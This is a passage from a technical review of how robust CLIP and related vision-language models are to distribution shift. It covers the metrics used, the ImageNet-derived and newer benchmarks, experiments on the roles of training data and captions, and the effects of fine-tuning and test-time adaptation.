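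Simpler measures don't remove the effect of ordinary accuracy either. Every model in the table has zero effective robustness, but from the first row to the last the drop in accuracy shrinks from 26.7 points to 15, and the share of accuracy retained under the shift rises from 56% to 83%. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports this share alongside effective robustness and finds that the two lead to similar conclusions about CLIP. That agreement may not hold for models that differ widely in ordinary accuracy.

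A model can also have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. If a change to training lowers standard accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little, the model rises above the line while getting worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the intervention causes:

τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*)

where *f*′ is the modified model and *f* the original. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist small pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so users would have done better with the unmodified models.

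Small test sets make accuracy estimates noisy. One of the video sets has 1,109 images, which at 50% accuracy gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points. An effective robustness of 2 points on such a set could easily be due to chance.

### The ImageNet variants

Most robustness results for CLIP come from a few test sets that reuse ImageNet's classes. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports for ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet. The same network scores 77.2% on ImageNet itself.

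| Test set | What changes | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, collected by nearly the same procedure | 65.6% |
| ImageNet-R | sculptures, paintings and other renditions of 200 classes | 39.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches in place of photographs | 27.6% |
| ImageNet-A | unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 4.5% |

Accuracy falls on ImageNet-V2, which may be surprising because it differs so little from the original ImageNet. People do about equally well on both, so harder or mislabelled pictures are unlikely to explain the drop. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) notes that sketches remove most colour and texture but keep an object's shape. A model that recognises a leopard mainly by its spots therefore does worse on sketches. ImageNet-R mixes many styles.

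ImageNet-A is a different kind of test because its makers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%) on it. For stronger models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy therefore bends sharply, and Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines instead of one. Rapid progress on ImageNet-A shows mainly that newer models make different mistakes from ResNet-50.

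Synthetic tests are a poor substitute for any of these test sets. Among the non-standard models in Taori and colleagues' study, robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

### CLIP's result in 2021

Before CLIP, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models, 86 of which included some measure intended to make them robust, and found that these measures gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. Larger training sets helped, but unevenly. In the best case on ImageNet-V2, extra data cut the accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line, at −0.23.

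The reduction of up to 75% in the robustness gap that OpenAI reported for CLIP was therefore a large advance. The figure compares how much accuracy the models lose under shift. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary model's accuracy falls from 76% to 36% and CLIP's falls from 76% to 66%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10, a reduction of 75%. CLIP still misclassifies 34 of every hundred shifted images, compared with 64 for the ordinary model, so the number of errors falls by less than half. The 75% reduction was the best case reported.

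Later measurements confirm that CLIP is far above the line. Crabbé and colleagues examined CLIP models with five architectures and several training sets. For every architecture, the models were most robust zero-shot and less robust after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Models trained only on ImageNet had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half their accuracy on the shifted sets.

Experiments on the causes of CLIP's robustness point mainly to its training data. Taori and colleagues had already found large effective robustness, up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, in image classifiers that were trained on extra data but had no shared embedding space with text.

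### A baseline fitted to other models

These studies use models trained on ImageNet to fit the line that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. The standard test resembles those models' training data, but the shifted test does not. CLIP learned from web images, so even the standard ImageNet test differs somewhat from its training data. Its standard accuracy is therefore lower than it would be on images like those it trained on, so the line predicts a correspondingly low shifted accuracy, which CLIP easily exceeds.

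Changing the standard test exposes the problem. Suppose a web-trained model scores 75% on ImageNet and 62% on some shifted set, where the ImageNet line predicts 50%. It has 12 points of effective robustness. Now suppose that it scores 82% on a standard test made of web photographs, and that other models with 82% on that test average 61% on the shifted set. The advantage is now 1 point, although the model and the shifted images are the same. (All these numbers are invented.)

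*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) used YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned web photographs, as a standard distribution alongside ImageNet. According to Crabbé and colleagues, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others when YFCC-15M was the standard. They kept ImageNet as their reference because it shows clear differences between models.

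Both results can be correct, because effective robustness depends on the model, the shifted set and the standard test. CLIP loses less accuracy than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, which is useful to someone who has only ImageNet scores and must choose a model for sketches. But this doesn't establish that CLIP would lose less accuracy when moved away from data like its training data.

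### Shifted images that resemble the training data

Whether a test set is shifted depends on the images a model was trained on. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which contains many sketches, so ImageNet-Sketch may be a shift for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 but not for CLIP.

Renditions such as drawings are a real distribution shift for models trained on ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) filtered ImageNet down to about a million natural photographs and trained ResNet-50 networks on subsets of them. Networks trained on equally large random subsets of the unfiltered ImageNet did not perform significantly differently on any test, including those made of renditions, so ImageNet evidently contains too few drawings to affect the results.

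To check how much a web-trained model's score depends on training images that resemble the test images, a tester can look up the training images nearest to each test image, or remove them and retrain. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* reports that removing these images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by a relative 11%, so resemblance explains some of CLIP's score on that test set but not most of it. Neither check is possible when the training data is secret, as it is for OpenAI's original CLIP.

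### Tests aimed at another model's weaknesses

The ImageNet variants became popular because ImageNet classifiers did badly on them, but CLIP may have different weaknesses that these sets barely test. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang et al., 2024) examines whether CLIP relies on the backgrounds of animal photographs. Its test, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal and divides the photographs of each into a common group, such as polar bears on snow, and a counter group with a plausible but unusual background, such as polar bears on grass. Both groups have the same correct label, so lower accuracy on the counter group suggests that the model was relying on the background.

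CLIP models of various architectures and training sets all did worse on the counter group. The unusual backgrounds had little effect on models trained on ImageNet, which reverses the usual ranking. The project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024), offers a theoretical explanation. If captions naming an object correlate strongly enough with part of the background, contrastive training aligns that background with the name. A polar bear's caption matches the snow almost as reliably as it matches the bear, and the loss does not distinguish which one the words refer to. Larger models and cleaner data reduced the problem.

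The cause of the drop is less well established than its size. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found gaps above 5 points for all the CLIP models it examined. With OCCAM, a method that isolates the object from its background before classifying it, the gaps for two of the strongest models were still roughly 10 and 6 points, so background cannot be the whole explanation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by hiding groups of pixels and measuring how the prediction changes. It attributes much of the drop to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. Viewpoint and size can change along with the background, since a polar bear on grass may well be photographed from a different position and from further away. The paper proposes a replacement, COVAR, which varies these factors systematically for each category.

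CounterAnimal has the opposite bias to ImageNet-A because it was designed to be hard for CLIP. It can therefore reveal a weakness in CLIP, but it cannot fairly rank CLIP against ImageNet models overall. Results for single animals are also noisy. *SwordBench* (2026) lists 109 images of polar bears on green backgrounds, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way at 50% accuracy.

### Newer tests

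Three more recent benchmarks move away from ImageNet's variants, each with a different idea of what counts as a shift.

**DeepBench.** *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written description of where a model will be used. GPT-4o uses the description to pick suitable image alterations from a fixed list. For example, it chose clouds for satellite images and never chose rain for X-rays. The researchers repeated each request ten times and kept the majority choices. They covered six fields, including driving, factory inspection and medical scans. The medical task was to name the type of scan, not to diagnose the patient. The shifts are chosen for realism but are synthetic, so the weak link between synthetic and natural robustness still applies.

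Users without labelled images can measure the label flip probability, which is how often altering an image changes the label the model gives it. This probability correlated closely with accuracy in most of the tests, but a model that gave every image the same label would get a perfect score of zero.

When labels are available, DeepBench computes two error ratios relative to CLIP. One compares total errors on altered images, and the other compares only the errors that the alterations added. On medical scans, SigLIP's ratio for added errors was 0.99, meaning the alterations added about as many errors for SigLIP as for CLIP. Its total ratio of 3.42 therefore reflects lower accuracy on clean scans (59%, compared with CLIP's 97%) rather than a serious lack of robustness.

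The ratio for added errors can also mislead. ALIGN, a dual encoder from Google, had a ratio of 10.39 on driving images, largely because alterations barely affected CLIP, which made the denominator tiny. ALIGN's total errors were only 5% above CLIP's. Koddenbrock and colleagues conclude that CLIP is the most robust of the three overall, but they compared a large CLIP with a base-sized SigLIP. Their results for different versions of CLIP suggest how much this mismatch could matter, since accuracy on clean medical scans ranged from 63% to 97% among models that OpenAI had trained on the same data.

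*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images. It uses everyday and street photographs in which annotators had already marked the objects. Two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well each object's name matches the photograph. A model flags a pair of photograph and name as unfamiliar if the score is very low or a different category scores higher than the correct one. The hard set contains pairs that both models flagged, and the easier set contains those that only one flagged. These pairs typically involve objects that are marginal to the scene or have an unusual form. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and each object appears in both a positive and a negative question so that a model cannot gain by always answering yes.

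| Model | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73% | 68.65% | 66.26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35% | 64.65% | 68.70% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Most of the errors on hard pairs were missed objects. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, confirmed 84% of the objects present in ordinary pairs and 41% of those in hard pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on hard pairs by about 10 points but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs by 14 points.

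Effective robustness is of little use for these data. Across the ten models that Lin and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy on ordinary pairs and accuracy on hard pairs is only about 0.23, which is too weak to justify fitting a line. The selection method is a bigger concern because the hard set, like ImageNet-A, consists of examples that were difficult for particular models, and some of the tested systems contain a CLIP image encoder. Replacing the scoring models changed the results by about 2 points at most, but the replacements were also trained to match images with text. OODBench therefore provides better evidence that question-answering models miss the same objects as CLIP-like models than it does about how they handle unfamiliar data in general.

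*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) tests models on segmentation (outlining objects) and question answering as well as classification. It compares 22 models on ImageNet-A, on pictures with misleading words attached, and on generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. For the generated set, an algorithm repeatedly recombined prompts and kept those whose pictures a classifier misclassified. One such prompt was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

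CLIP's accuracy on the generated animals was 38.25%. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist tiny pixel changes did worse than plain CLIP on most of the tests, with 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on objects carrying misleading labels. SigLIP 2 was the most robust across all three tasks, whereas in DeepBench CLIP had done better than the original SigLIP.

For segmentation and question answering, Jia and colleagues had to attach extra components to the image encoders, and these components differed between model families. For question answering, they used SigLIP 2 through PaliGemma 2, which has its own language model, and CLIP through an older design. The classification results are therefore the cleanest comparison of the encoders, although the models still differ in training data.

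### Reporting robustness today

A report on a new model needs little more than the following:

1. Describe the shift, and give standard and shifted accuracy on the same classes, with the number of images and margins of error.
2. Publish the reference models and the fitted line along with the effective robustness. For a modified model, add the relative robustness. If the reference models don't follow a line, give the pairs of accuracies and leave effective robustness out.
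3. Repeat the calculation with a standard test from a source other than ImageNet, preferably one close to the model's own training data.
4. Search the training data for images that resemble the shifted ones. If the data is secret, don't describe the test images as unfamiliar to the model.
5. Include a test that targets the weaknesses of the model's own family, and at least one whose images nobody selected by looking at a model's errors.
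6. State the model's exact version, size and input resolution, and fix the wording of the class descriptions before looking at shifted results. OpenAI found that CLIP can be sensitive to phrasing, so choosing the wording on the shifted set would inflate the score.

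## Finding out what produces the robustness

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. It was trained on different and many more images, with captions instead of class labels. It also uses a contrastive loss, places images and text in a shared space, and classifies images using written descriptions. Comparing the two models cannot show which of these differences made CLIP robust. Researchers therefore train new models that differ in only one or two respects and compare their effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted images beyond what accuracy on unshifted images predicts.

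### The same images with captions and with labels

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, needed images that had both captions and labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, so they looked up the original titles, descriptions and tags, and recovered text for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. The text contains the name of the image's class in 94% of cases. They trained a small CLIP on these pairs, then trained the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the same images with their labels.

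On most of the shifted test sets, the two kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. The small CLIP had real captions, a contrastive loss and a shared space, so these three together are not enough to produce the robustness.

A second experiment tested whether training on captions is necessary for robustness. It used YFCC-15M, a set of captioned photographs on which CLIP does become robust. The researchers started with an image encoder trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that matches two altered copies of the same picture. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the 1.7 million images with exactly one match, and fine-tuned the encoder as a classifier on those labels. The resulting model had no text encoder and no shared space with text. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted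 sets, while a CLIP trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness. The captions still supplied the classifier's labels, but simple word matching was enough to extract them.

Fang and colleagues dealt with the remaining candidates the same way. The first row of the table is based on earlier work that they cite.

| Candidate cause | Held fixed | Varied | Effect on effective robustness |
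|---|---|---|---|
| number of images | source of the images | random subsets of different sizes | none |
| captions | images and image encoder | captions or class labels | little or none |
| a better text encoder | images and captions | random or pretrained starting weights | none, though accuracy rose |
| wording of class descriptions | a trained CLIP | over a hundred choices of template and class name | no real gain |
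| contrastive loss | ImageNet's images | three image-only methods | little or none |
| source of the images | near-absence of language | ImageNet or YFCC-15M | large |

Some wordings did raise effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. A classifier that guesses at random does equally badly on both test sets, so mixing random guesses into a model's answers also raises its effective robustness. The gains from wording were no larger than those from mixing in guesses.

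The caption experiment is better at ruling out a large effect than a small one. Even with the fullest captions, the small CLIP reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches. When sketch accuracy is that low, a real but modest difference in robustness might change it by only a fraction of a point. The captions were also a poor training signal, since replacing them with templates such as "A photo of a drake" raised ImageNet accuracy to 50.5%, about the same as training on labels.

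### Mixing sources of data

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, changing the data should change the robustness even when everything else stays the same. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six data sources: YFCC, LAION (image-text pairs from general web pages), Conceptual Captions, Reddit, Shutterstock and Wikipedia. They kept the loss and the ResNet-50 image encoder fixed, and used no more than 15 million pairs in most experiments.

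No data source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet's household objects. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others on ImageNet-R's renditions. Models from all six sources fell on the same line on ImageNet-V2. Every one of these models had a shared space, so having one does not determine how robust a model is. The experiment does not separate the effect of the images from that of the captions, because each source has its own style of both.

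A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had robustness between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate result, and changing the proportions moved robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Extra data can still make a model more accurate on both the standard and the shifted test, but adding a large, weaker source to a small, strong one will probably give lower effective robustness than the strong source alone.

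Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to predict the effect of a mixture without training on it. They trained one model per source and averaged the models' output scores with equal weights. The averaged predictions fell on the same line as those of a single model trained on an equal mixture. A builder with an existing model can therefore estimate the robustness of a combined dataset by training a second model on only the candidate source and averaging the two models' outputs.

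### Removing sketches from the training data

Attributing CLIP's robustness to "the training distribution" is still vague. CLIP might learn better features from varied photographs, or it might simply have seen many sketches. Two studies by largely the same researchers removed images from LAION and retrained CLIP, and reached quite different conclusions.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, the researchers started with about 200 million LAION pairs and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, measured by cosine similarity between CLIP image vectors, and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image. This left a training set no closer to any test image than ImageNet is.

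Similar training images explain a small part of CLIP's robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. They were a plausible cause because about 3.1% of the sketches have near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet. CLIP also correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but 35% of those with no similar counterpart. Removing 8.3 million similar images from the training data, however, lowered accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so roughly 31 of the original 36 points of effective robustness remained.

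The pruning removed close matches to the test images but kept other images in the same style. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, similar dog sketches were removed while sketches of cats and chairs stayed. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* describes a stricter experiment, in which researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, judging mainly by whether the picture preserved fine texture. They used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the remaining images. At least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's most heavily pruned dataset were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% of LAION before pruning.

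They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier confidently identified as natural. For comparison, they also trained it on a version of this set with 13 million images replaced by renditions, and on 57 million images drawn at random from LAION. The model, loss and dataset size stayed the same. The accuracies below are averages over test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

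| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million at random from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Swapping renditions into the training set more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. Without them, CLIP generalised from photographs to renditions about as well as ImageNet-trained models do. The natural-only training set probably still contained some renditions, since about 5% of the images classified as natural in a held-out test were not, so the model's 17.8% accuracy on renditions if anything overstates how well CLIP generalises to a style it has never seen. On most rendition sets, the natural-only model was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on the same number of random LAION images, and this ratio barely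 changed between 4 million and 57 million training images.

Sketches in the training data do not explain all of CLIP's robustness, though. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain photographs, the natural-only model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION. Something about varied web photographs must account for this, but neither study isolates it.

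Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This fits the idea that CLIP can combine what it learns about dogs from photographs with what it learns about sketching from sketches of other things. The best overall balance for a fixed dataset size is less clear, because the paper's text gives one to three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption gives the reverse ratio.

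### How captions could help

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that diverse images only partly explain the robustness. They prove that detailed captions can make a simplified model with linear encoders less dependent on misleading cues.

Suppose a model must tell cows from other animals, and nearly all the cows in the training set stand on grass while the other animals do not. One number, *z*₁, measures how cow-like the animal looks, and another, *z*₂, measures how grassy the background is. Both average 1 for cows and −1 for other animals. Within each class, *z*₁ has a variance of 1 because cows look very different from one another, while *z*₂ hardly varies because grass looks much the same everywhere.

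1. A classifier trained on labels relies on the grass, because it is the steadier cue. For animals on the wrong background its accuracy is at most one third, which is worse than guessing.

2. Contrastive training behaves differently. With *z* for the image's features and *z*′ for the text's, their similarity comes to roughly

   *s* ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ *z*ᵢ *z*′ⱼ

   where *C*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly feature *i* of the images varies together with feature *j* of their captions in the training data.

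3. If the captions describe each cow's appearance in detail, the weight linking cow-like images to cow-like text is 1 plus the variance, or 2. The weight linking grassy images to cow-like text is close to 1. The description "a photo of a cow" mentions no background, so an image's score for it is about 2*z*₁ + *z*₂.

4. A typical cow on a beach has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = −1, for a score of 2 − 1 = 1. The score is positive, so the model says "cow". Some cows look less typical, and accuracy on animals with the wrong background comes to 69%.

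5. If the captions say only "cow" and never describe the animal, the first weight drops to 1. The beach cow's score is then 1 − 1 = 0, and accuracy falls to 50%.

Describing the particular cow in a caption helps because the loss also contrasts a photograph of one cow with the captions of other cow photographs. Grass appears in almost all of these photographs, so it doesn't help tell them apart. In the theory, describing the exact shade of the grass makes almost no difference.

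Xue and colleagues identify a second mechanism, in which captions for one class help the model learn about another. If every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, a classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. Pictures of wolves may have bare trees in the background, but the label "wolf" leaves them out. A caption that mentions the bare trees lets the model learn that trees need not be green.

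This mechanism can require a lot of data. In the paper's example of label-trained classifiers failing, the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the true one, and incidental features appear at a third of their usual strength. Label-trained classifiers reach at most 60% accuracy. The paper's formula implies that contrastive training succeeds in this case only with more than 3,584 classes, even if the captions mention everything. If the misleading feature were only twice as strong as the true one and there were 254 classes, captions would have to mention each incidental feature more than half the time.

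The experiments support the theory on a small scale. In one, the model had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the background colour matched the group in 99.5% of training images but was random in the test. Simulated captions that specified the exact digit made contrastive training more robust than training on labels, while captions that specified the exact shade of the background had little effect. On real captions from COCO and Conceptual Captions, the researchers trained small networks on top of frozen encoders. Relative to their ordinary accuracy, the contrastive models were more robust than the classifiers, and replacing captions with labels reduced that advantage. But their ordinary accuracy was lower, so the two kinds of model had similar accuracy on shifted images.

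These results may be compatible with those of Fang and colleagues. A Flickr title such as "Reflected Duck" gives little information about how the pictured duck differs from others, so the theory predicts only a small benefit from such a caption. Fang and colleagues also found that a CLIP model trained on template captions behaves much like a classifier, as the theory predicts for captions that only repeat the label. Neither study compares poor and detailed captions for the same large set of web images, which would be the decisive test.

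### Two newer tests of language

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, compared CLIP with DINO, which learns from images without any text. Both models used the same architecture, the same 10 million web images and the same number of passes through them, but only CLIP received the captions. They then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's vectors.

| Test | CLIP | DINO |
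|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |

Captions helped greatly with fine distinctions such as car models, whose names people often write down, but they did not improve robustness. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, CLIP lost 12.8 points and DINO lost 12.9. On the CIFAR pair, CLIP lost slightly more than DINO.

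This comparison can't settle the question, because both robustness tests use new photographs much like the old ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that even completely changing the data source makes no difference on ImageNet-V2, so that test is unlikely to reveal an effect of captions. Fitting a classifier also replaces CLIP's zero-shot method, with which CLIP is most robust. When Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images on which the encoders disagreed, CLIP tended to group pictures by the object or text in them, and DINO by colour and style. That might give CLIP an advantage on sketches, but they did not test any.

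A study from October 2026 added language to ordinary classifiers instead. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used two methods, both with a frozen language model. In explicit guidance, the language model turns a written description of each class into a vector. Training then penalises the image encoder when the similarities among its image vectors differ from the similarities among the corresponding class vectors:

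*L* = *L*(classification) + (λ/*N*²) ‖*S*ᵥ − *S*ₗ‖²

Here *S*ᵥ and *S*ₗ are the two tables of pairwise similarities in a batch of *N* images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Image and text vectors never have to lie close together, so this method uses language without building a shared space. Implicit guidance passes the image features through a frozen block from a language model before classifying them, and uses no descriptions.

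| Test | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (unshifted) | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 10.6% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Waterbirds, water birds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Accuracy rose on both the shifted and unshifted sets, and Gowda and colleagues report no fitted line that would separate extra robustness from the general gain in accuracy. Explicit guidance multiplied the odds of a correct answer on TinyImageNet by 1.34. If the odds on ImageNet-R had grown by the same factor, accuracy there would have risen to 13.7%, so only about 1.3 of the 4.4 points gained look like extra robustness. This estimate is rough because the true slope of the line could raise or lower it.

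The Waterbirds result is more direct evidence about misleading cues, because the training data pairs water birds with water and land birds with land. Both methods helped when the background didn't match the bird, but the models still misclassified about four in five of the water birds on land. The results for implicit guidance may be partly due to the optimiser, which the researchers changed only for that method.

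### What is still in dispute

Researchers largely agree that the training images have the biggest effect on robustness to the ImageNet shifts. They disagree about whether captions help beyond making it easy to collect varied images. Fang and colleagues found that they don't, but used noisy captions, while Xue and colleagues found that they do, but used small models. Crabbé and colleagues found that CLIP models encode an unusually large number of distinct concepts, including the non-robust models trained on ImageNet's images and Flickr captions. This suggests that language changes what a model represents without necessarily making it robust.

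It is also unclear which property of web photographs produces the robustness that remains after renditions are removed. All the experiments that isolate a cause used far less data than current models do. The researchers who trained on natural images alone expect their result to hold at larger scales because it was stable across a fourteenfold range of dataset sizes, but their largest training set was only a seventh the size of OpenAI's.

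No experiment here shows that the shared space itself adds robustness. Fang and colleagues found that a model can be robust without a shared space, and can have one without being robust. A shared space may still make robustness easier to use, because a builder can define new classes in words instead of fitting a classifier to a narrow set of labelled images.

### Why fine-tuning lowers effective robustness

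Fine-tuning is a second way to test what causes the robustness, because it starts with a robust model and changes the training. Earlier work cited by Fang and colleagues found that CLIP's effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning.

Part of this fall follows from the definition of effective robustness. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises ordinary accuracy, which raises the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. If actual shifted accuracy stays the same, effective robustness must drop. OpenAI saw this when it fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's vectors without changing the encoder.

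When fine-tuning on ImageNet also changes the encoder, accuracy under distribution shift often falls. The loss is computed only on ImageNet, so it doesn't penalise changes in the model's behaviour on sketches. Using any cue that predicts ImageNet's labels lowers the loss, even if the cue is a background or texture that sketches lack. The analysis by Xue and colleagues shows that training on labels favours whichever cue varies least, which is a reason to expect the model to rely on such cues.

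*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. The results below are for one mid-sized model. The last column gives the odds of a correct answer on shifted images divided by the odds on ImageNet. This ratio is a rough stand-in for effective robustness and assumes that a shift always divides an ordinary model's odds by the same factor.

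| Version | ImageNet | Shifted average | Odds kept under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.4% | 68% |
| fine-tuned on labels | 81.3% | 54.1% | 27% |
| fine-tuned with the contrastive loss | 82.3% | 56.3% | 28% |
| penalty on changes to the weights | 75.5% | 62.4% | 54% |
| penalties on changes to the outputs | 83.3% | 63.0% | 34% |

The version in the third row kept the contrastive loss and continued to match images with text, but it still lost most of its effective robustness. On a ResNet-50, its accuracy under shift was slightly lower than with labels. Narrow training data therefore seems to cause most of the drop in robustness, whichever loss function is used.

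A model with lower effective robustness isn't always worse to use. On wildlife camera photographs, a small zero-shot CLIP model identified only 12.9% of animals at locations reserved for testing. Fine-tuning it on photographs from other locations raised this to 60.2%.

### Restoring robustness after fine-tuning

The simplest repair is to average the old and new weights:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where θ₀ holds the original weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α is between 0 and 1. For a linear classifier this is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the fine-tuned model sees a photograph of a dog and scores "dog" 4 and "wolf" 0, while the original slightly prefers "wolf", at 1 to 0. The average is 2 to 0.5, which is correct. On a sketch the roles may be reversed, with the original confidently right and the fine-tuned model slightly wrong, and the average is again correct. In a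 deep network averaging weights only approximates averaging scores, but it needs a single pass per image instead of two.

Crabbé and colleagues measured how far a few components of each image vector stood out from the rest as models moved along this path between original and fine-tuned weights. This measure closely tracked effective robustness along the whole path. Most of the robust zero-shot models had such outliers, and fine-tuning removed them. The outliers are better regarded as a sign of robustness than as its cause, because fine-tuned models without them were still more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

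Yuan and colleagues instead constrain the function the model computes. During fine-tuning, they make an altered copy of each training image and penalise the model if its output on that copy differs from the original CLIP's. A second penalty discourages the model from predicting differently on an image and its altered copy. For a small CLIP model, fine-tuning without either penalty reduced accuracy under distribution shift from 49.8% to 45.4%. Adding only the second penalty raised it to 48.5%, and adding both raised it to 52.2%.

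With both penalties, all three models reported for ImageNet beat their zero-shot versions on ImageNet and on the shifted average. This is what a user wants, but it only partly recovers effective robustness, as the odds in the table show. The penalty on weight changes kept more of the odds but gained less on ImageNet, and it left the other two models' shifted accuracy below the zero-shot level. The paper is unclear about which test sets make up the average.

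### Adapting to the test images

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, drawing new information only from unlabelled test images. The June 2026 study *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compared more than 20 methods in one codebase. Some methods, such as TPT, change parameters for each image. TPT makes many random variants of the image, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the class descriptions until the combined prediction is more decisive. Other methods leave CLIP unchanged and either store information about earlier test images or combine predictions across variants.

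On the four main ImageNet variants, zero-shot CLIP averaged 57.2% accuracy. The best method, TPS, which shifts each class's text vector, reached 63.0%. TPS also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself, from 66.7% to 70.3%, so only part of its gain is extra robustness. Almost half of the improvement on the variants came from ImageNet-A.

The researchers then varied the components separately. Raising the number of update steps from 1 to 20 improved TPT from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. With a single step, using more variants of each image added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS, and keeping only the high-confidence variants added about 3.0 and 7.8. ZERO, which takes a vote among the high-confidence variants and updates nothing, averaged 60.9%, compared with 59.9% for TPT. Much of the benefit therefore comes from extracting more evidence from each image, which CLIP can use without further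 training.

The best method depended on the shift. Methods that store information from earlier images did best on specialised categories such as pets and satellite scenes, where OnZeta raised average accuracy from 63.8% to 69.4%. Adjusting the layers that rescale the network's internal signals worked best for noise and blur. DeYO, which does this, raised accuracy on those images from 25.5% to 35.0%, but added less than one percentage point on the ImageNet variants.

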